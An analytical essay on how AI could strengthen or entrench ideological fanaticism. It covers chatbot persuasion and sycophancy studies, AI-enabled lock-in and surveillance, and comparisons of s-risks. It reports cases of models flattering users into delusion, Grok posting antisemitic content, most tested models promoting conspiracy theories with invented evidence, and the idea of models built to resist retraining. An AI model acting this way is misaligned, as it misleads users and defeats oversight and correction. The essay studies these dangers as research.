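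Loyalty to a candidate seems harder to shift than an opinion about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). That is more than television-style advertisements usually achieve. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the models also made inaccurate claims, especially in support of right-wing positions.

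A movement with a good AI could win converts more effectively than any human missionary. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. The movement's opponents could use the same technology, so the outcome may depend on which side's assistant people listen to.

### Assistants that agree

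An assistant can strengthen a belief even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Many tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people had asked whether they were in the wrong and readers had decided that they were. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

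In an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real personal quarrel with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became 25 percent more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (2025) also reports that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often. Personal quarrels have much lower stakes than holy wars, but fanatics also feel sure that they are right and give little thought to the other side.

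*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on political views with 3,285 people. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a brief conversation with an agreeable bot made attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while a disagreeable bot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. The agreeable bot had this effect mainly because it presented only the facts that suited the user. These changes are much smaller than those in the debunking experiments, but one short conversation cannot show what years of daily agreement would do.

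A chatbot without special instructions did not make people's political views significantly more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found more cause for concern in a puzzle about number sequences. Suppose someone thinks the hidden rule is "rising even numbers" when it is really "any rising numbers". If a chatbot gives him only examples that fit his guess, such as 8, 10, 12, even a perfectly rational person will become surer of it, because no example contradicts him. In the experiment, a chatbot without special instructions behaved just like one told to confirm users' guesses, and users' confidence rose by 5.4 points. A believer who asked for examples of his enemies' wickedness might become more certain in the same way.

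In the most alarming cases, chatbots have reinforced delusions. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that the discovery was not real.

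On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, whose delusions were both political and personal, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for a massacre of Indians by British troops in 1919. He had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. But Chail had formed his aim before using the app, so the chatbot probably encouraged the plan without creating it. Such cases also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make people worse, because nobody counts the people whom a chatbot has talked out of a delusion.

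Companies can make their assistants less sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model overly flattering. The company partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up ratings in training. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are older than the leading assistants of late 2026, so the 49 percent figure may not apply to them. But if users prefer agreement, companies will still have a commercial reason to provide it.

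### Who sets the assistant's character

A few sentences of instructions can change an AI assistant's character. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Its developer, xAI, said Grok had echoed extremist users because an update told it not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The instructions were in use for about 16 hours, and xAI apologized after a public outcry. xAI apparently did not intend the result, but a regime that wanted an assistant to behave this way could silence any critics at home.

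Models also differ in how readily they follow instructions to deceive. Costello and colleagues told four leading models of early 2026 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 points |
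| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such orders, but three of the four developers had not done so. This resistance protects users only if the people who control the model want to keep it.

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese models follow their government's line. This censorship prevents an assistant from correcting false beliefs about forbidden subjects, though it does not turn anyone into a fanatic. A fanatical government could use similar rules to stop assistants from questioning its creed. The same rules might moderate other fanatics, such as rebels whose beliefs threatened the government.

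### Choosing an agreeable assistant

Even people who are free to use a challenging assistant may avoid it. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred agreeable bots, and they considered those bots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If the effects on extremity are additive, a person's views will become more extreme when more than about 46 percent of their conversations are with agreeable bots (2.28 ÷ (2.68 + 2.28)), which could easily happen if they choose freely.

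He might also drift away from people who disagree with him. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that the effect described in its title developed over time.

Fanatics could also build their own assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, to answer questions that China censors. A movement could use similar training to put its own doctrine into a model.

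However, some believers may still use assistants that disagree with them. The strongest assistants come from companies that are not fanatical, and a believer may want one for his work even if he dislikes its views on religion or politics. He might then ask it about his creed out of curiosity. Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking tools into search engines and social media, where people would come across them without looking for an argument, but warn that conspiracy believers might see the tools as part of the conspiracy.

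### From belief to willingness to harm

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary Americans or Britons, not fanatics, and changing a person's beliefs does not necessarily change their willingness to harm others. Someone may stop believing that Jews control the banks and still hate Jews, or may believe it all his life and never hurt anybody. The wish to punish also rests partly on moral claims. An assistant can show a fanatic that his enemies did not commit a particular crime, but it cannot use facts to refute the claim that unbelievers deserve endless pain.

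A better experiment would recruit people from several countries and creeds who show strong certainty, Manichean hatred and readiness for violence, perhaps through prisons and programs for former militants. For a year, some would use an assistant that challenged their beliefs, some an ordinary assistant, and some an assistant that would not discuss religion or politics. A fourth group would choose among the three. Comparing this group with the others would show whether letting people choose their assistant cancels any benefit of the challenging one.

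It would be unethical to give violent people an assistant that encouraged them. Researchers could instead find people who already used an agreeable assistant and pay a randomly chosen half to switch.

The study would mainly measure participants' wish to punish their enemies. Participants could say how many of their enemies deserve to suffer and for how long, as in the survey about creating a hell. They could also make choices that cost them money, such as whether to give some of their pay to wounded civilians on the other side. Researchers would repeat these measurements several months after participants stopped using the assistants.

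Measuring violence itself would be much harder. Suppose that 5 percent of participants would normally commit a violent offense during the study and that a challenging assistant reduced this to 4 percent. Researchers would need about 6,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and they would be unlikely to recruit that many committed fanatics.

Even a successful experiment would mostly measure effects on followers rather than leaders. A leader who controlled a powerful AI could have it retrained whenever it contradicted him, and it might then carry out his aims without questioning them.

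## How advanced AI could make fanatical aims permanent

A leader who can retrain any AI that contradicts him still ages, depends on soldiers and has enemies abroad. These limits have ended or softened many fanatical regimes. According to the permanence premise, advanced AI could remove these limits.

Holden Karnofsky relied on this idea in a series of essays about AI, but admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his account of it was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes a much more detailed case. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper discusses only briefly whether anyone would want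 to do this.

### How values could outlast their founders

A regime that wants to last must record what it stands for in enough detail to settle questions its founders never considered. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI could question a founder about thousands of imaginary cases and learn to judge new ones as he would. If computers could simulate a whole human brain, the regime could even keep a working copy of the founder.

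Digital records can also survive almost without error. Suppose a regime keeps 11 copies of a file, each with a 1 percent chance per year of having a particular bit wrong, and once a year resets them all to match the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 2.3 billion, whereas with three copies the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 3,400. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the regime would keep them far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

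Even if an AI's original values were stored perfectly, its values could change as it learned about the world. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting the original version whenever a difficult question comes up and checking whether it agrees with the more experienced one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the regime could ban the argument. By preventing careful thought in this way, the regime might preserve a creed that would not have survived it.

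AI could also staff the army, the police and the ministries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal, but Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. The regime would not need AI more capable than humans, and it could test its systems slowly and at great expense because it could stop others from building rival systems.

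A regime could use loyal AI to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching all 26 million North Koreans would cost $2.3 trillion, or 76 times their country's GDP. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. After a decade at the fastest rate, watching everyone would cost $7.6 billion a year, roughly what North Korea now spends on its military and nuclear program. At the slowest rate, that would take about three decades. A regime could also save money by watching only for serious threats, such as attempts to build powerful weapons.

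MacAskill thinks surveillance might eventually become unnecessary. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and whoever designs them can choose what those minds want. A dictator could fill his country with beings who sincerely support him.

Finally, rulers might stop dying of old age. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that copies of a human brain might each pursue their own happiness, which could bring them into conflict. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so his copies would have reason to fear one another.

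A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last and carried a 10 percent risk of overthrow, the regime would have a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than 10 million years. But it would have to halve its annual risk each period, which no past regime has done for long.

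### How past regimes ended

The table sets these technologies against some of the ways in which regimes have fallen or changed course.

| What happened | Examples | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Stalin, Mao | Life extension or a digital copy |
| Colleagues removed him | Robespierre, Khrushchev | AI officials loyal to him |
| Troops refused orders | Petrograd in 1917, Moscow in 1991 | AI soldiers and police |
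| Foreign armies invaded | Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge | Much stronger defenses |
| Insiders lost faith | Late Soviet Union | Officials whose values do not change |

Removing only one obstacle would not be enough to make a regime's aims permanent. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because other things usually bring him down first. Stalin and Mao were unusual in holding power until they died. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

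Althaus and his co-authors point out that internal protest did not overthrow any of the most fanatical totalitarian regimes. AI would therefore help such regimes most by keeping the ruler alive and foreign armies out, rather than by preventing popular revolt.

### What could break a lock-in

Comparing copies catches only errors that the copies do not share. If the founders made a mistake when they specified their values, every copy would contain it, and error correction would preserve it. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the drift it wanted to, but they concede that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source. They are also unsure about cyberattacks, since a highly centralized system might have a weakness that affected all of it at once. Even if a lock-in failed, the victims might not benefit, because an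 AI that had drifted from its founders' wishes could keep hurting them for another reason.

Rivals are a larger obstacle. The paper's claim about millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. MacAskill argues that a single country could use the same methods within its own borders, but it would have to keep its share of world power. The clearly fanatical regimes are currently very far from dominance.

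The ruler might also change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could reflect on his values or give up power, though he thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue with the dictator. To make a punishment permanent, the ruler would have to make himself unable to relent, which future technology might allow. MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith, and that a political extremist might do the same to prove his loyalty.

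Most people would have a good reason not to make their aims permanent, because they know they might be wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goal its founders could not later change. A fanatic is the most likely exception. If he is certain that he is right, he gains nothing from being able to revise his beliefs, and he risks losing his faith one day. However, people who sound certain do not always act that way, and even a zealot might hesitate before irreversibly altering his own mind.

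### Whose wishes the AI would serve

A lock-in would preserve different things depending on what the AI was aligned to. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes three possible targets: a person's present wishes, the wishes he would have after learning and reflecting more, and fixed principles that do not depend on any one person. It then describes a hypothetical case in which the head of a theocratic state obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. He has presided over the torture and execution of thousands, backed terrorists around the world, and let guards rape female prisoners before their execution so that they would be damned.

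An AI aligned to his present wishes would obey him. Judging by his record, he would use it to crush dissent and impose his religion on others. He has so far left it to God to damn people, so his record does not show that he would order a man-made hell, though the AI would not stop him if he did.

Preference idealization, in which an AI acts on what a person would want after learning and reflecting more, sounds safer than following the person's current wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a version of it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He distrusted any fixed list of rules because the programmers might choose the wrong ones, and because future generations might condemn some practice that is ordinary today, as people now condemn slavery. He argued that an AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster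 and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete before he had finished it, but the general idea has survived.

Yudkowsky hoped that this process might soften even a terrorist group's aims. In his thought experiment, which Althaus and his co-authors summarize, terrorists capable of building an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to see that they should not just give it a list of rules. They might include the whole world in the process, and reflection might then remove most of their fanaticism. Althaus and his co-authors reply that fanatics could steal or adapt the technology without becoming humble, much as past regimes built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming wiser. This reply is convincing. Yudkowsky's hope also depends on the AI idealizing the wishes of all humanity, among which those of a few terrorists would count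 for very little. If the AI idealized only the ruler's wishes, nobody else's would balance them.

Althaus and his co-authors doubt that idealization would improve the ruler's aims. He may wish to be more devout and unyielding, not more thoughtful. He may also deny that learning more should change his beliefs. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. The ruler would also suffer terribly if he learned that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about him might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs.

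The last point is weaker than the others. Idealizing a ruler's preferences means working out what he would want if he knew the truth, and the AI could try to do this without telling him anything. If he knew that his religion was false, he might want to keep his uninformed self from finding out, but he would have little reason to torture real people for that purpose when convincing imitations would do.

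### Whether a false belief could survive full information

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of a wish that depends on a mistake. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

The ruler's wish to punish unbelievers may be like Alfred's wish. If he wants them to suffer only because he mistakenly thinks God commands it, full information would remove his reason. But after decades of hatred, he may want them to suffer whether or not God commands it. He would then still have the wish after learning that his religion was false, though he would lose his excuse for it. Nobody could tell from his past behavior which is true, because he would have persecuted unbelievers in either case.

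The result would also depend on how the AI gave him the information. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before he reads it, then believe afterwards that it helped him see the truth. If a person's values are whatever the right kind of reflection produces, no independent fact can settle whether that reflection should include reading the novel. Carlsmith doubts that any single procedure has the authority to determine a person's values, and he thinks people ultimately have to decide for themselves which processes to trust.

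Suppose an AI simulated the ruler 1,000 times and gave each simulation the same facts in a different order. If 600 of them renounced the persecution and 400 became more determined, there might be no correct answer to what he "really" wanted. Whoever chose the order would in effect choose the outcome. A compassionate designer might start with the lives of the ruler's victims, while a loyal cleric would start with scripture and end the process at the first sign of doubt.

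*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the hope that someone certain he is right might agree to a neutral procedure because he expects it to vindicate him. But he would need to give up the power to stop the procedure, and he might still explain away the evidence.

Fixed principles would avoid these difficulties if reasonable people chose them. An AI with a firm rule against torture would not need to predict what the ruler would think after a century of reflection. But the ruler might choose the principles himself and tell the AI to follow a holy book. Even that could restrain him slightly. Christian and Muslim teaching leaves hell to God, so an AI that followed this teaching strictly would refuse to build a hell. It might still enforce every earthly punishment the book allowed, and the ruler could choose which interpretation the AI treated as correct.

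### How a small fanatical power could last

Fanatics could make their aims permanent without controlling the whole world. Althaus and his co-authors cite a forecast from the website Metaculus that gives a 74 percent chance that several powers will have transformative AI, and one of those powers could be fanatical.

A power that holds 1 percent of all resources would be outmatched 99 to 1 if everyone else united against it. It could survive only if defense were far easier than attack, or if it could make an attack too harmful to the attackers. North Korea has deterred attack in the second way, though the American economy is more than 900 times the size of its own.

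Space might favor defenders even more. MacAskill argues that if a star system is much easier to hold than to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. He acknowledges that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary because someone invented a better way to attack. But if civilization eventually discovered every important technology, no such inventions would be left to make. No one knows whether defenders would have the advantage at that point.

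Stronger powers might also choose not to intervene. Most countries respect one another's sovereignty, which usually prevents wars. Voters may care little about distant victims, or fear that criticizing another culture's punishments will look bigoted. If the victims were digital minds, some people would doubt that they could suffer. Althaus and his co-authors note that the United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, and might have stayed out if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor.

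Such examples suggest that a fanatical power would be safest if it tormented only people already under its control and left its neighbors alone. Fanatics have often been too aggressive or overconfident to do this, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that they would last.

The technology that could let fanatics make their aims permanent could also help other powers restrain them. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty if each could check that the other's military and police AI would obey it. Fanatics could then agree to spare their prisoners in return for lasting security, and neither side would have to trust the other's promises. But the fanatics would have to be willing to make this bargain, and a treaty that guaranteed their borders without protecting prisoners would make matters worse.

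### AI systems that refuse

A fanatic's plans would fail if his AI refused to carry them out, much as the Moscow coup of 1991 failed when troops refused orders. Developers already try to give their models principles of their own. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to follow a written constitution. Althaus and his co-authors endorse a proposal that such documents should forbid AI from helping with a coup, even at the request of company executives or government officials. A similar rule could forbid AI from helping with torture.

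A more general rule to obey the law would give less protection. The rule would help prevent a coup, since coups are illegal by definition, but after a successful coup the new ruler could legalize whatever he wanted to do to his enemies.

A written rule also works only if training makes the model follow it under pressure. When researchers told leading models to promote conspiracy theories, most complied, though models might more firmly resist orders to torture people.

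Copies of an AI would also vary less than people in whether they refuse orders. If a ruler needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.6 percent. If he instead uses 100 copies of one AI that always make the same decision, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 95 percent. Reliable training could make the AI almost certain to refuse, which nobody can do with soldiers, but it could also make the AI almost certain to obey.

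The main weakness of this safeguard is that whoever controls a model's training can change the model. A ruler who took over an AI company could order its engineers to remove the rule, and one who stole a model or downloaded an open one could retrain it himself. Refusal would therefore help most while a fanatic still depended on models whose training other people controlled.

Developers could try to make a model resist retraining, so that even its owner could not turn it into a torturer. But such a model would also resist attempts to correct its values, so any mistakes the developers had made in those values would be locked in.

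## How large the risk is beside other sources of suffering

Fanaticism could raise the risk of deliberate suffering and still be a minor danger overall. The stronger claim that it is a leading source of the worst outcomes depends on how much suffering fanatics would probably cause and how much would come from other sources. Nobody can measure either amount, but a rough calculation shows where people are likely to disagree.

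### An estimate with invented numbers

We can estimate what share of the future's resources fanatics will spend on tormenting people by multiplying four numbers. The guesses below are invented, and the high guess for each number is ten times the low one.

| Factor | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that fanatics hold a lasting share of power | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that those fanatics want suffering for its own sake | 3% | 30% |
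| Chance that they act on this wish | 5% | 50% |
| Share of all resources they then devote to it | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected share of all resources | 0.0000003% | 0.003% |

The high guess for resources would fit fanatics who held 1 percent of the universe and spent a tenth of it on punishment. The final high figure is 10,000 times the low one, even though a tenfold disagreement about any single factor would be ordinary. One person's errors might partly cancel out if they are too pessimistic about one factor and too optimistic about another. Disagreements between people may cancel out much less, because people who are pessimistic about one factor tend to be pessimistic about the rest.

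The factors also depend on one another. Suppose that one in ten fanatical powers has leaders who want endless punishment, that these leaders impose it 90 percent of the time, and that other leaders never do. Then 10 percent of the powers have leaders who want it, and 9 percent impose it. Estimating these two averages separately and multiplying them would give 0.9 percent, a tenth of the true figure. Ignoring such links can also make the estimate too high. For example, the fanatics keenest on punishment may be the most likely to provoke their neighbors and lose power.

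The size of the future also cannot show which kind of suffering is worst, because a larger future would leave more room for every kind. If there were room for 10²⁰ minds, even the low guess would imply an expected 300 billion victims, more than 30 times the number of people now alive.

### Farmed and wild animals

Animals now suffer on a much larger scale than the victims of any fanatical regime. Meat producers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, and fish farms kill roughly another hundred billion animals. The number of land animals killed for meat each day matches the number of people fanatics have killed in the worst atrocities since 1800. Wild animals are far more numerous. Soils alone contain something like 10¹⁹ mites, insects and similar creatures, though nobody knows whether they can suffer.

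A critic of Althaus and his co-authors estimated that wild-animal suffering today is between 10³ and 10¹⁵ times as bad as any ideological atrocity in history. The estimate is very imprecise, but even its low end is a factor of a thousand. The critic asked why a desire to kill one's enemies should shape the distant future more than a desire to preserve wild nature for its beauty.

Althaus replied that people who love nature do not want animals to suffer. If technology could remove the pain and keep the forests, they would lose nothing they care about, unlike someone who wants his enemies in pain. He also expects altruists to own some of the future's resources and to spend them on ending such suffering. Nature lovers might accept payment to allow this, but fanatics would refuse such offers. He added that wild-animal suffering on its present scale is not an s-risk.

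The reply is right about what people want, but it makes the remedy sound too easy. Some people value nature because humans have left it alone, so any intervention would take away something they value. Althaus grants that many would dislike advanced technology such as nanobots, though he thinks they might accept gentler methods. Removing predators and disease might also change a forest greatly.

He also argues that wildlife would become an s-risk only if people spread it to other star systems, insisted that the animals keep suffering and refused all help for them. He compares this attitude to fanaticism, though he admits that this stretches the definition. But settlers who wanted living planets could spread the suffering without insisting on it, if they seeded the planets with animals and gave no thought to hunger, parasites or predators. The Center on Long-Term Risk also points out that billions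 of planets in the Milky Way may be able to sustain life, and some of them may already contain suffering animals.

Indifference can last a very long time. The Center says a future civilization might leave such animals to suffer because it doesn't care, has other priorities, or fears making things worse. Better forecasting would reduce that fear. People might also care more as they become more able to help, if they tend to discount suffering they cannot prevent. Althaus notes that videos of people rescuing dogs from drowning or deer from the ice attract millions of viewers.

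Farmed animals are a better test, because people can already reduce their suffering by buying different food, and most people don't. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that indifference to animals could lead people to exploit them more, and more harshly, in future, and could help spread wild-animal suffering. Until good, cheap cultivated meat exists, farmed animals are helped very little by the fact that nobody wants them to suffer.

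Whether altruists could pay to end incidental suffering depends on how much they own and how much more the painless alternative costs. Suppose they own 1 percent of all resources, and everyone else would switch to painless methods if somebody covered the extra cost. If those methods cost 0.1 percent more, the altruists would have to spend about a tenth of what they own. At 1 percent more they would have to spend nearly everything, and at 2 percent they could not afford it. Incidental suffering is therefore easier to end than suffering that somebody wants, but it may continue.

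### Digital labor and misaligned AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that slave owners allowed suffering because they gave their victims little moral consideration. Digital minds could suffer for the same reason. A civilization spread across the galaxy might force enormous numbers of them to do its computing. It might also simulate whole worlds for research, including many generations of animals that suffer as they evolve.

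This kind of s-risk is unlikely if engineers can easily build minds that work just as well without suffering. Some writers expect digital minds to be happier than biological ones, because their designers could choose what they feel. But if preventing suffering took some effort, an owner who did not care about it might not bother.

Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would probably be indifferent to suffering too. Most goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering, so the Center expects few alignment failures to produce an AI that aims to cause it. An indifferent AI might still run computations that involve suffering if they helped with its plans.

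A "near miss" could be worse. If developers almost succeeded in teaching an AI to care about suffering, a small error might make it pursue suffering instead of preventing it. OpenAI made a similar but harmless error in 2019, when a bug reversed a language model's training goal. The model was supposed to avoid text that people rated badly, but it learned to produce as much of it as it could.

Deliberately created suffering could also come from malevolent individuals, faulty AI or threats that are carried out, with no fanatic involved. So even if it makes up most of the future's expected badness, as Althaus and his co-authors find plausible, fanaticism would account for only part of it.

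The dangers from fanatics and from misaligned AI also partly exclude each other, since a fanatic cannot use an AI that has escaped human control. Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger from misalignment but could increase the danger from fanatics. For this reason, and because partial success could cause near misses, the Center doubts that work on alignment reliably reduces s-risks. Althaus and his co-authors add that some escaped AI systems might be fairly cooperative or even kind, while others might be as cruel as Stalin.

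### Less likely but possibly worse

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the deliberate creation of suffering an unlikely goal for any given agent. The strong conclusion could still hold if such suffering were bad enough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a civilization devotes 1 percent of its resources to work done by suffering digital minds. The expected share is 0.1 percent, about 33 times the high guess for fanatics. Fanatics would then be the greater danger only if they caused more than 33 times as much suffering per unit of resources, or more than 300,000 times as much on the low guess.

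A factor of 33 is easy to imagine, because a torturer would be trying to cause as much pain as possible. A factor of 300,000 is much harder to assess, because nobody knows how intense suffering can become. The ranking therefore depends not only on the four factors in the table but also on a quantity that nobody can estimate well.

A comment defending *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst risks come from fanatics and malevolent people rather than from "pure conquerors". A conqueror who only wanted territory would have no reason to torment anyone forever and would be open to bargaining. This is a good reason to fear a fanatic more than a conqueror with the same power. But there may be many more conquerors, companies and AI systems willing to tolerate suffering than fanatics who want it.

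In *A typology of s-risks* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2018), Baumann warns against treating the example that comes most easily to mind as typical. He thinks s-risks plausibly come from a broad range of sources. People may judge a man-made hell more probable than a badly designed simulation only because it is easier to picture.

### Who counts as a fanatic

Some critics doubt that fanaticism is a fair category. People seldom call themselves fanatics, and a government could use the word to discredit anyone who firmly opposed it. One commenter on the 2026 essay asked who would decide which ideologies qualify.

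Althaus and his co-authors answer that their definition depends on three traits, not on the content of an ideology, and that a mainstream ideology can meet it. They also warn readers not to demonize fanatics, and they think trying to strip them of all power, whatever the consequences, would itself risk conflict.

This is a good answer as long as they apply the definition consistently, but they don't always do so in their head count. They suggest that 200 to 250 million Christians could qualify, based partly on a 2023 survey in which about 20 percent of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion over all areas of American society". Agreeing may show a wish for religious power, but it does not show hatred or support for violence. Their estimate that about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam is better evidence, because these people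 endorse killing someone for their beliefs.

A sociologist who commented on the essay objected that its focus on zealots misses a danger in respectable, confident worldviews. The sociologist cited the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists including Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued that reason can serve domination and mass destruction when people use it only for efficiency and control. Althaus replied that the Nazis had rejected Enlightenment values from the start and merely "kept the trains running". But he agreed that a society can keep its technical skill while losing its capacity for moral reflection.

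Such a society resembles the civilization that runs suffering minds because they are cheap, whoever is right about the Nazis. Its leaders might be calm, tolerant and open to evidence about everything except the harm they were doing. Focusing on fanatics could make this danger easier to overlook.

The objection to the label "fanatic" weakens the core argument less, because the argument can be made without the word. It could refer only to people who want endless punishment, refuse to compromise and hold lasting power. Such people would be just as dangerous, though it would be harder to say how many there are.

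### Fanatics for the far future

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a major moral priority, could also produce fanatics. Another commenter warned that a dogmatic person might "do the math" and decide that an almost infinitely valuable future justifies any means. For example, someone who trusted such calculations completely could justify killing millions of people for a one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10²⁰ good lives, because that chance is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, about 12 times the number of people alive today.

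Althaus and his co-authors share the concern, and write in a footnote that effective altruism, a movement that includes many longtermists, might itself become fanatical. This is one reason they prefer to rely on the rule of law and the separation of powers, which are more concrete and leave less room for interpretation.

The calculation does not require certainty, since a one-in-a-billion chance was enough. Longtermists, unlike fanatics, usually stress how little they know, but that doubt would not rule out an atrocity. A person could revise his beliefs readily, hate nobody, and still conclude that he should commit one. Like the "Bayesian Nazi", he would be dangerous without meeting the definition of ideological fanaticism. A firm rule against atrocities would restrain him better than doubt, provided that he kept to it even when, by his calculation, breaking it seemed better.

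Most such people would want a happy future, so they would be less likely than a religious retributivist to want anyone to suffer. They might still come to blame their opponents for enormous harm. If they counted delaying utopia as destroying 10²⁰ lives, and thought each life destroyed deserved a century of punishment, the sentence would last 10²² years.

There are probably few potential fanatics of this kind today. Althaus and his co-authors think there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 radical negative utilitarians, who might in principle welcome the end of all life because it would end suffering. They add that prominent negative utilitarians such as Brian Tomasik emphasize cooperation and compromise. But numbers matter less if AI lets a few people seize power without followers. People who worry about the far future are also unusually likely to work on AI.
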